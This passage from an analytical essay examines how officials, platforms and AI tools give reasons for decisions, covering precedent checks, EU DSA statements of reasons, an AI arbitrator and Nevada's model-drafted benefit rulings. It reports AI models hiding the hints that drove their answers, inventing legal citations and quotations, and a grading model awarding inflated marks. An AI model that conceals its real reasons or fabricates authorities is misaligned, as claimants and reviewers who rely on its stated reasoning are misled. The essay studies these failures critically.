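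Yes-or-no factors also hide differences of degree. If the first claimant reported ten days late, it seems wrong for her case to protect someone who reported three years late. HYPO addressed this with dimensions, which are factors that vary in strength, and Prakken and Ratsma also use them. With lateness measured in days, the precedent would protect people who relied on advice and reported up to ten days late, but would not decide cases with longer delays.

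Whether a precedent applies also depends on how broadly its factors are described. Suppose the first waiver rested on a misleading letter and the next claimant relied on a misleading phone call. The precedent covers her if letters and calls both count as official advice, but not if they are separate factors. Bench-Capon's *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* reports that Canavotto and Horty found some cases that past decisions constrain only when a model uses intermediate factors, such as official advice, and others that they constrain only when it uses basic factors alone. Bench-Capon concludes that intermediate factors should help explain a decision but should not determine which decisions precedent rules out. That would make the check easier to audit, but it would also let an office treat the letter and the phone call differently without saying why.

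Prakken and Ratsma did not assign directions by hand but treated a feature as favouring an outcome if the two were correlated in the data. They warn that this fails when features interact, for example if a purple colour suggests that a mushroom is edible only when it is large. Using the method on an office's past decisions would be even riskier. If officials had waived citizens' debts more readily than foreigners', the program would count citizenship in the claimant's favour and require later officials to do the same. A person with legal authority should approve the list of factors and the side each one favours.

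Coding thousands of files by hand is expensive. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) concerns cases that nobody has coded into factors. A language model that extracts factors from letters and case notes would save a great deal of work, but the office would need to compare the model's factors with those identified by experienced officials before relying on them. The office should also let claimants see and correct the factors recorded for them.

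### When past decisions already conflict

Real offices will have contradictory decisions on file before they install any check. Suppose a second official, unaware of the first waiver, collected from a claimant with both *a* and *l* because of *l*. The files now rank each above the other. If the reason model were applied literally, it would then permit no decision in any new case, because the files would be inconsistent whatever was added.

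Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a remedy that Horty had suggested, which is that a new decision may not add any new conflict. In the overpayment example this works better than one might expect:

- A claimant with *a*, *h* and *l* must get a waiver. The first case ranks advice and hardship together above lateness, and the second case does not contradict this because its claimant had no hardship.
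- A claimant with *a*, *l* and *w* must repay. The second case ranks lateness above advice, so lateness with a warning also outranks it, and the first case involved no warning.
- A claimant with only *a* and *l* may go either way.

Canavotto proves that the rule always permits some decision and never requires both outcomes at once. She also shows that the check is practical. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million possible pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but her shortcut needs at most 900 comparisons if the office has 300 past decisions for each side.

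The third group of claimants still has a complaint, because the rule limits the contradiction without resolving it. Two people with the same facts can get different answers indefinitely. Someone in the office has to choose between the two precedents.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one past case requires a later dispute to be decided for the plaintiff and another requires it to be decided for the defendant. Courts usually resolve such conflicts by rank and date, which the basic model does not record. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) attaches a court and a position in time to each case, which a program would need to prefer a higher court or a later ruling. The equivalent for a benefits office would be to let a tribunal's decision prevail over a caseworker's.

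### Correcting a bad precedent

An office can distinguish a precedent and keep its ranking, or overrule the precedent and give the ranking up. The check treats every decision in its files as binding, so the first official to face a new combination of factors decides it for everyone who follows, even if she is inexperienced and in a hurry. *Vavilov* does not bind agencies so tightly to their own past decisions, and an automated check should not do so by accident.

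Deleting one file will often not overrule a precedent. If forty later waivers also rested on *a* when *l* was present, each establishes the same ranking. The office would have to withdraw them all as precedents, or announce that from a certain date it will no longer follow them, and give its reason for the change.

A successful appeal can also affect other people's cases. Suppose a tribunal overturns the decision to collect from the second claimant. An official may meanwhile have refused a waiver to someone with *a*, *l* and *w* only because the check blocked it. Without the overturned decision, the check would have allowed either outcome, and nobody has yet decided that person's case on its merits. The office can find such people by rerunning the check without the overturned decision, and it should then reconsider their cases.

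### Whether the precedents explain the model

Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how a more interpretable model could justify a prediction, and that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". In Hadfield's terms, it produces a justification. For example, a model might recommend collecting a debt because of the claimant's postcode, while the program cites a past case with the same factors, in which the office collected because of a late report and a warning. The stated reason would be lawful and backed by a real precedent, but it would not be the reason for the model's recommendation.

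The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Čyras's approach can be used this way, since researchers have classified the mushrooms with it directly. Prakken and Ratsma answer that only developing and testing each approach will show which is right. This seems fair for research, but a benefits office that already has a list of factors and a file of reasoned decisions has little need for an opaque model.

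If the office uses a model anyway, it could use the precedents to constrain the model as well as to explain it. The model would propose an outcome and a reason, and the check would block any proposal that reversed an established ranking. Training alone does not guarantee this, even for a language model trained on past awards, because it does not forbid reversals.

The constraint would also limit the effect of a hidden influence such as postcode. Once the office has decided a case with a particular set of factors, the reason model requires the same outcome in every later case with exactly that set, as long as the files are consistent. With two factors on each side, there are nine combinations in which both sides have something in their favour, so the postcode could affect at most nine decisions, provided that officials record the factors honestly. With ten factors on each side, there are over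 a million such combinations, and most claimants might be the first with their combination. The office would then need to test the model directly, for instance by changing the postcode to see whether the recommendation changes.

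## Statements of reasons from online platforms

A program can compare past decisions only if someone has recorded them in the same terms. In the European Union, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and send a copy, in set fields, to a public database. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, platforms sent about 3.8 billion of these statements of reasons in the 180 days to early September 2026, or some 21 million a day.

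### The notice, the complaint and the outside appeal

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires a company that stores content for its users to give them a statement of reasons when it restricts that content for being illegal or for breaking the company's terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments and suspending an account. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) summarises what the statement must contain: the facts behind the restriction, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision. The statement must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act gives no benchmark for this, so each platform largely decides how precise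 to be.

Suppose a platform removes a museum's photograph of a nude marble statue. If the platform explains that its rules ban nudity, the museum can reply that the same rules make an exception for art. If the platform said only that the post broke its rules, the museum would not know which rule to dispute.

The museum can send that reply through the internal complaint procedure that Article 20 requires. The procedure is free and stays open for at least six months after the decision. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform left the post up. Software may help handle complaints but may not decide them alone, and qualified staff must supervise. These rules give users more protection than Uber's drivers had when software blocked them, but an employee could formally supervise thousands of decisions without reading any.

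If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the museum take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the costs even if it wins. Their decisions do not bind the platform, and the museum can still go to court.

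### What platforms send to the database

Article 24(5) requires online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, to send their statements to the Commission for its database, which opened in September 2023. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the database's fields.

| Field | What the platform enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, demotion, age limit, suspension of payments or account, and others | At least one |
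| Ground | Illegal content, or content incompatible with the platform's terms | Yes |
| Explanation of the ground | Free text, up to 2,000 characters | Yes |
| Facts relied on | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Category | One of 16, such as "violence" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" | Yes |
| Keywords | Narrower labels, such as "nudity" or "phishing" | No |
| Link to the law or terms | A web address | No |
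| Source | The platform's own initiative, or a notice from someone else | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated | Yes |
| Language of the content | A language code | No |

Platforms must remove personal data from their entries in the database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that entries also leave out the post itself and the user's options for redress. The database has no field for the outcome of a complaint. A researcher who finds the museum's entry therefore cannot see what the photograph showed or whether the platform later restored it.

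The Commission's front page lists 367 active platforms and reports that 43% of decisions were fully automated. These totals are a poor guide to social media, because a few marketplaces send most of the statements. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to Maynard's personal site, *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which summarises the Commission's files. By comparison, the eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million statements in the whole second half of 2025, all of which Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected for *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

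### Company terms in place of law

Platforms almost always cite their own terms rather than a law. Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements that 15 platforms sent in November 2023 and estimated that over 99.8% relied on the platform's terms. The Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 is 99%, according to tportal's Croatian news article *Dvije godine DSA-a*.

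Platforms have good practical reasons to rely on their own terms rather than the law. Laws on speech differ between member states, while a company's terms can be the same everywhere. A platform that relied on French law would normally have grounds to restrict a post only in France. Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from September 2023 to January 2024 and found that platforms had applied 99% of the restrictions across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

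The practice makes it easy for a platform to have a permitted reason, because it writes its own terms and can make them broad.

People can also get different reasons for the same content. If two traders post the same advertisement for counterfeit watches on different sites, one might learn that he may have broken the law, and the other only that he broke a contract. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms' reporting practices differ. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that they report content under their terms when it breaks both the law and their policies. Facebook and Instagram record some of the content they find themselves as illegal. Snapchat cites its terms, but in 28.9% of cases it also ticked an optional box marking the content as illegal. X sends the database statements only about illegal content. Nobody could use the database to follow one advertisement across sites, because it does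 not contain the advertisements.

### Vague grounds

The most frequent category in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues argue that the Commission's list encourages its use, whereas critics usually blame platforms for taking the easy option. Every breach of a platform's terms fits this category, including breaches that also fit a more specific one, and the list has no rule for choosing between them. Some content fits no other category. Until July 2025 the list had a category for pornography or sexualised content, but the Commission dropped it, and "nudity" and "adult sexual material" are now keywords under "other violation". A platform that classified the museum's photograph conscientiously would therefore have to use this category.

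Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort passages from the terms of 31 large services into the database's categories. It chose the catch-all 1,330 times out of 6,225, more than any other category, although it had no legal exposure. This is weak evidence, because when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's labels matched, and only 12% did for the catch-all. The overlap in the Commission's list is stronger evidence, since anyone can check it.

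They also treat the 99.8% figure as the share of statements in the catch-all category, which seems to confuse the ground for a decision with its category. A platform can give its terms as the ground and still choose "scams and/or fraud" as the category. So nearly universal reliance on terms does not by itself show that the stated reasons are vague.

The free-text fields are better evidence of vagueness. Ranucci and colleagues report that explanations in earlier studies were often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. In another study, Eßer and Spanakis matched 100 TikTok statements to the clauses of TikTok's terms and found that both the statements and the clauses were often too broad to be informative, in which case a link to the clause would not have helped the user.

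Ranucci and colleagues mention Wagner and colleagues' finding that a platform's written terms accounted for only a fraction of its removals. A user of such a platform may receive an unfaithful reason, one that cites a clause its moderators did not apply.

The studies used the copies in the database, so they do not establish how vague the notices to users are. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real statements, one per platform, on what a later reviewer would need to know, but did not examine the versions that users received. A notice to the museum could include the photograph, which the database copy cannot. Still, the rule on personal data does not stop a platform from writing "photograph of a statue, removed under the nudity rule" in a field that holds 5,000 characters.

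### How platforms report automation

A user's GDPR rights over automated decisions depend on whether software alone made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared the statements with the platforms' mandatory transparency reports, which give totals for the same half-year. TikTok marked the decision as fully automated in 91% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram did so in none, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked almost every decision as manual and dated it the same day as the content, which the researchers find implausible.

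The numbers of decisions also do not match. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative, under their terms, in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
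| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Trujillo and colleagues caution that such gaps are not enough to establish which figure is right or what caused the difference. Some may come from different ways of counting. Suppose a moderator removes an image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One platform might report one manual decision and 10,000 fully automated ones, while another might call all 10,001 "partially automated". The researchers want the Commission to define these categories more closely. Differing definitions would not explain why X reported nearly 21 million actions under its terms but sent the database no statements about them.

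### Consistency without the content

Nobody can calculate an inconsistency rate for platforms' reasons from the database, because it records only restrictions. A rate for "nudity", for example, would also require the posts containing nudity that the platform left up. Even for the restricted posts, a reader cannot check whether a post contained nudity or differed from other posts in a relevant way.

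The near-uniform application across countries means that when a platform removed the museum's photograph, it removed it in Portugal as well as Poland. The platform could still have left up another museum's almost identical photograph in every country.

Comparisons between platforms are also risky. Papaevangelou and Votta cite an early study in which TikTok filed over 350 times as many statements per user as X. The gap probably has more to do with which decisions X reports than with how strict each platform is.

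The data are useful for finding contradictions in what a single platform reports about itself, as with X's same-day manual decisions. They can also reveal sudden changes. If a platform moved half its nudity removals from one category to another in a week, a regulator could ask whether it had changed its rule or only the label. The regulator would have to ask fairly soon, because the Commission takes the daily files offline after 18 months.

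For products, barcodes could partly make up for the missing content. An optional field lets a marketplace enter the barcode of an illegal product. If marketplaces filled it in, an auditor could look up an unsafe toy, compare the grounds that different sites gave for removing it, and then find exceptions by searching the sites for sellers who still offered it.

For other content, an auditor needs the posts. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from platforms, but Ranucci and colleagues describe this access as unreliable so far. Outside dispute bodies are better placed because users bring them cases from several platforms and the bodies can ask for the content.

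### What reversal rates mean

Platforms reverse many of their own decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that they overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* finds that in the second half of 2025, very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39%. That count uses the platforms' own figures and covers only those that disclosed outcomes.

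Reading 45.3 million complaints at two minutes each would take about 1.5 million hours, or half a year's work for roughly 1,700 employees. TikTok alone reported 5,827 moderators in 2023, so cost does not seem to rule out having a person read each complaint.

A reversal rate of 39% covers only the decisions that users chose to challenge, so it does not show what share of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Half of the wronged users complain, and so do 3% of the users whose posts were rightly removed. The platform receives 25,000 justified complaints and 28,500 unjustified ones. If its reviewers judge every complaint correctly, they reverse 47% of the challenged removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. If only a fifth of the wronged users complain and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 26%.

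A low reversal rate is not reassuring either, because reviewers who uphold every decision would also produce one. The number of reversals is more useful. Platforms reversed 17.7 million decisions in six months, and most of these were probably mistakes, though a platform may also reverse a decision to avoid paying for an outside dispute. That number leaves out people who never complained.

The outside bodies see an even more selected group of cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, tportal reports. One of them, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, found breaches of platform rules in 86% of more than 1,000 cases of suspected scams that someone had reported and the platform had left online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches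 in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). That figure is alarming, but it covers only content left online, so it cannot be compared with a rate for wrongful removals.

These bodies often lack the evidence to judge the stated reason. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, Appeals Centre Europe's chief executive writes that by the end of March 2026 it had been able to review the content in fewer than 150 disputes over suspended accounts. In most others, the platform could not or would not supply the content. If a body finds for the user whenever the platform sends nothing, its reversal rate rises without anyone learning whether the suspension was justified. Sullivan and colleagues add that the way platforms pay for disputes rewards the bodies for handling more cases, although the original aim was better decisions, and they call for empirical study of the effect.

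### Set fields and useful reasons

Some researchers think platforms can satisfy the law through the database without providing useful information. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier finding that platforms formally comply but omit many of the optional details that would make the data useful. Kaushal and colleagues warn that companies may use the database mainly to display their compliance. A platform can fill in each required field by selecting "other violation" and pasting the same sentence into every explanation.

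Set fields are useful because nobody can read 21 million explanations a day. Trujillo and colleagues could compare 630 million statements with the platforms' own totals only because every platform had answered the same questions. If X had given its reasons only in prose, the contradictions in its account would have stayed hidden. Lenders' reason codes have the same advantage, since a regulator can count them.

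That is a good defence of the database, but not of a vague notice to the museum. The platform can send the Commission the codes and write the museum two plain sentences about the photograph. Researchers would then assess whether the database fields allow comparison and whether users can respond to the notices.

Better fields could make the statements easier to compare. Ranucci and colleagues propose a required field for the kind of rule the platform enforced, because the present categories are mostly about harms. A marketplace that removes a seller for failing an identity check has no suitable category. Like Trujillo and colleagues, they also want more of the optional fields to become compulsory. If these were free text, the result could be more boilerplate. A code for the exact clause and its version seems safer, since a platform that really applied a clause already knows which one it was.

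Even precise codes could be false, so someone would have to check a sample of statements against the posts. A regulator could draw 500 statements at random from one platform and obtain the posts and the notices sent to users. If the cited clause did not fit the post in 50 cases, the true share for that platform would probably lie between 7% and 13%. The regulator could also apply the same clauses to a sample of posts that users had reported and the platform had left up, to begin counting the exceptions that the database leaves out.

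## Language models that draft reasoned decisions

When a platform pastes the same sentence into thousands of statements of reasons, a reader can see that nobody wrote it for the particular case. A language model removes that clue because it can write a full decision for every file, with the facts, the rule and an argument connecting them. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, offers decisions drafted this way for small construction disputes, and Nevada's employment department has planned them for unemployment benefit appeals. In both systems, a person reviews and signs the draft.

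### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by a private arbitrator's decision, called the award. Courts can refuse to enforce an award on limited grounds but do not normally rehear the case, so a mistake in the reasoning is hard to correct.

The AI arbitrator has been available since 3 November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and if either declines, the case goes to a human arbitrator as usual. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the association does not consider the tool suitable for disputes that involve live witnesses or complicated facts.

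The association developed the software with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Law360 (2025) puts the number at about 1,400. Construction lawyers and arbitrators then helped refine it. The awards include the arbitrators' reasoning, so the model had examples of how arbitrators justify their decisions as well as what they decide.

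National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes an arbitration process in which software drafts the award. The claimant uploads exhibits and legal authorities, and the software writes descriptions of them that users can edit. The respondent files an answer. The association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object. The software then summarises the whole case, and both parties check and comment on the summary. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The software then writes the analysis and a proposed award, which the arbitrator can revise or reject before signing a final version.

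The parties check the summary at a good point in the process. If a builder claims $40,000 for extra work and the summary leaves out the email in which the owner approved it, the builder will notice because he knows his own case, and he can object before anyone knows who will win. But the published descriptions don't mention a similar chance to comment on the draft award. If the software summarises the email correctly and then misreads the clause on written approval, only the arbitrator can catch the error.

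### Forecast savings and missing awards

Akin Gump reports that the association expects a typical low-value case to take 30 to 45 days with the AI arbitrator instead of 60 to 75. The association also expects cases to finish 20% to 25% faster and to cost at least 35% less. The two time forecasts are hard to reconcile, since a fall from 60 days to 30 would save 50% of the time and a fall from 75 to 45 would save 40%. The 20% to 25% figure may come from trials and the larger savings from a projection.

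Either way, the numbers are the association's own and do not describe completed cases. The AI arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The opt-in rule may be part of the reason, because a party that owes money and benefits from delay has little incentive to agree to a faster process. The association still planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

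In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one side's submissions. Dechert suggests that parties use it for a trial run. This could help a small firm that cannot afford a lawyer's opinion on whether to sue. It could also let a large contractor try twenty versions of the same claim and file the one that wins most often. If the wording made the difference, two claims with the same facts would end differently, and the reason would appear in neither award.

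The American Arbitration Association promised "consistent, transparent results" in its announcement *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because awards are usually private. The association could submit the same file several times, then resubmit it with the parties' names swapped or the claims reworded, and publish how often the proposed outcome changed.

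A losing party may also try to block enforcement. The New York Convention, the treaty by which most countries enforce one another's arbitration awards, defines an award as one "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump warns that a party could argue that software made the award. The arbitrator's signature reduces but does not remove this risk. Law360 expects challenges to focus partly on whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment, a question similar to the one the Amsterdam appeal court asked about Uber's risk team.

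### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Construction firms can refuse the AI arbitrator, but someone who has lost her job has no other office to ask for unemployment benefits. Drawing on press reports, the Cornell law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) writes in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that Nevada's employment department intended to use a Google cloud service to cut the time for a ruling on a benefits appeal from three hours to five minutes. The model uses the hearing transcript and the documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and it includes its own analysis. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, reviews the recommendation and signs and issues it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

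Investigating disagreements is sensible because the department can learn where the model goes wrong. But it also makes it easier for referees to sign the model's draft than to disagree, since a referee who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and then faces an inquiry. The department could offset this by also investigating a random sample of the rulings that referees sign unchanged.

Five minutes is also very little time to check a draft. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words of transcript, which take more than half an hour to read. A referee who conducted the hearing would not need to read all of it, but she would still have to compare the draft's findings with what the witnesses said.

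Errors of fact matter more here than in many offices. Experts quoted in the press coverage warned that a Nevada district court may not substitute its judgment for the referee's. Suppose a claimant testified, "I didn't quit", but the transcript dropped "didn't" and the draft found that she had quit. If the referee signs the draft, the court may have to accept that finding. Courts have already issued orders containing similar mistakes. Pasquale cites a report that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

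### Persuasive reasons for either outcome

A referee can check a draft's quotations against the transcript, but it is harder to check whether the reasons in the draft produced its recommendation. Suppose a claimant was dismissed for arriving late three times after a written warning, because her bus route had changed, and state law refuses benefits to people dismissed for misconduct. A model could write that she knew the rule and broke it repeatedly, which shows disregard for her employer's interests. It could instead write that she told her manager about the bus and kept trying to arrive on time, so she showed no wilful disregard. Both paragraphs are lawful, fit the facts and read well.

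A model can write both paragraphs in seconds. A human referee could also write either one, but it would take her some time, and she might change her mind if she found one difficult to write.

An agency can find out more by running the model again. Suppose it submits the claimant's file 20 times, and the model recommends refusal 14 times and approval 6 times. Each refusal would give the late arrivals as the reason, although the other six drafts recommended approval on the same facts. The referee who receives one of these drafts ought to know that the recommendations were split. The agency can also test the stated reason, as the Californian county could have done with its eligibility program, by deleting the late arrivals from the file and running the model again.

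*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied a similar method to models' written reasoning. The researchers put hints into multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not legal disputes, so the figures cannot be applied to a current model in a benefits office. But the results show that a model can use information and still omit it from a full chain of reasoning. In a benefits file, the hint might be a claimant's foreign name or a caseworker's irritated note.

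Whether this makes the final decision unfaithful depends on how the referee uses the draft. If she weighs the evidence, reaches her own view and signs the draft because it expresses that view, the reasons are hers, however the model arrived at them. If she signs nearly everything, the model's recommendation determines the outcome, and the hidden influences on it also influence the agency's decisions. The signed document does not show which of these happened.

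### How well models write judgments

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the 2025 qualifying exam for adjudicators at Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. Software searched statutes and past rulings for the models. The researchers ran the test after the human candidates had sat the exam, under the same time limits. They had not seen the questions and could not correct the output.

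The written part asks for a judgment on an invented dispute. Candidates need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors. The official examiners marked the models' judgments, and the researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, mark them using the same criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the examiners | 37 | 30 | 8 |
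| Total from GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Use of legal provisions, examiners (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |

All three failed, and their fundamental errors would have disqualified them regardless of points. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on largely irrelevant rulings and addressed a problem that was not in the case. Claude's outcome was largely correct, but the examiners found its reasoning contradictory. A reviewer who checked only whether the right side had won might have signed the judgment.

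GPT-4.1's judgment at first impressed even the examiners, one of whom remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This matters for Nevada's five minutes, because only careful reading by specialists revealed the errors. The models did much better on questions with definite answers. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 was right about 99% of the time on yes-or-no points such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. So a referee could safely spend less time on dates and fees and more on whether each cited provision exists and supports the point.

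The examiners' marks are also imperfect. According to the paper, they faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. Both models had the same case, so either one of these criticisms is wrong or the paper misreported it. The examiners probably also knew that software had written the judgments, which could have made them stricter. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 51 points or more for every model.

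The study covers one dispute, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested, so a current model would probably score higher. The gap between the markers may also have narrowed, though in Arunkumar's tests the quality of even GPT-6 Luna's marks depended on the question. An agency that uses one model to check another should therefore ask the checking model narrow questions, and test it on drafts with known errors before trusting its approval.

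### Giving models and judges the same case

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested how consistently GPT-4o decides by giving it a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, did not. Sympathy did influence the judges.

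In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) treat this result as a sign of "machine coldness" and argue that such consistency can make rulings less acceptable to the public. They have a point when the law calls for a judgment about the person, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship. But sympathy for a defendant was not a permitted reason in the appeal, and the judges would probably not have cited it in an opinion. If it swayed them, their stated reasons did not fully reflect why they ruled as they did, and GPT-4o did better on consistency of reasons.

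The experiment does not show that GPT-4o would treat like cases alike in a benefits office. The researchers chose two features to vary, but an office's files differ in thousands of ways, including wording. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o several times, and one model's behaviour may not carry over to the next. An office would have to repeat the experiment with its own model and files.

### Whether an official can delegate thinking

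Pasquale's objection would remain even if a model passed every such test. He argues that in many cases the law should require a human to work out the reasons in response to the arguments people make, not merely approve reasons already written. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a ticket based on a video of a car passing a red light, or an online fishing licence, provided the applicant can appeal to a person.

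One defence of Nevada's plan is that referees have always been able to use clerks, and the model is a new kind of clerk. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas a model predicts the next word. A ruling should reflect intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, including some understanding of how a refusal will affect the person who receives it.

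He also relies on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women objected that the land was sacred, for reasons they did not want to disclose publicly. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, and the court held that relying on a summary of key ones was not enough. Justice Burchett said that the minister could have help in finding out what the documents contained, but "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel said that someone who reads only a summary considers another person's view of the representations.

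Under this reasoning, Nevada could use a model to organise the file but not to weigh the evidence for the referee. In a later Australian case, the submissions ran to over 700 pages. Pasquale thinks it would be too controlling to require a minister to read every page, but that the minister should personally consider the core arguments that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the government needs more decision-makers.

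American law gives claimants less support on this point. Pasquale notes that US courts focus on whether an agency has explained its decision, not on whether an official considered the arguments. British and Australian courts can also set aside a decision if the official relied so heavily on technology that she did not exercise her own discretion, but the United States has no such doctrine. An agency could therefore satisfy American courts with good explanations written by a model, even if no official had thought about the case.

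The reply to Pasquale starts from how officials work now. A referee with a backlog may decide a case in a few minutes and copy paragraphs from her last ruling. If she spends twenty minutes correcting a model's draft that deals with all the claimant's arguments, the claimant gets a better-reasoned decision. Pasquale himself mentions that the legal scholar Adam Samaha has partly defended rubber-stamping as a way to get adequate decisions at a tolerable cost. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) adds that officials can also make up reasons after deciding, and that legal rules against this have had limited effect. Caputo thinks people should compare a model's false statements with officials' own, which are probably more common than people expect.

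This reply depends on the twenty minutes. The Polish examiners found the errors in the models' judgments because they read them carefully, and a plan that allows five minutes for the whole ruling leaves no time for that. The state could also test the reply by assigning 200 appeals at random, half to referees working with drafts and half to referees working without them, and having senior referees decide the same appeals again without knowing the first result or how the first referee had worked.

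But the duty Pasquale describes is partly about respect for the claimant, so a lower error rate would not fully answer him. His argument from how models work seems weaker than his argument from *Tickner*. If the referee has read the evidence and formed her own view, a person has considered the claim, and it matters little that software then wrote the paragraphs. If she has not, a draft from a sympathetic human clerk would be no better than one from software.

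The referee could meet much of the objection by writing two sentences, before she sees the draft, that state the outcome she favours and the finding that decides it. The model would then draft the full ruling, and the software would alert her if its recommendation differed from hers. Her two sentences would be a faithful reason, because she would have reached the decision on that basis. They would also reduce the draft's influence on her, because she would already have committed to an outcome. Even if this took an hour, the state would save two of the present three hours.

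Enforcing a duty to think is difficult. Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits" and pointed out that someone would have to define rubber-stamping and verify it, that even random audits cost money, and that courts, which may want audits, often lack the power to set them up. Caputo proposes signs that are cheaper to check, such as an official approving drafts faster than anyone could read them.

### What the record of a decision must preserve

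An auditor can look for such signs only if the agency has kept the right records. *Record Sufficiency*, which also assessed platforms' statements, examines the step from the evidence in a file to the final status, which organisations often fail to record. It calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if a later reader, using only the record and the items it cites, can explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these uses. The right-hand column applies them to the claimant who was late for work, supposing that the referee refused her benefits.

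| Question | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The employer says it dismissed her for misconduct |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | She says her manager had accepted the late arrivals |
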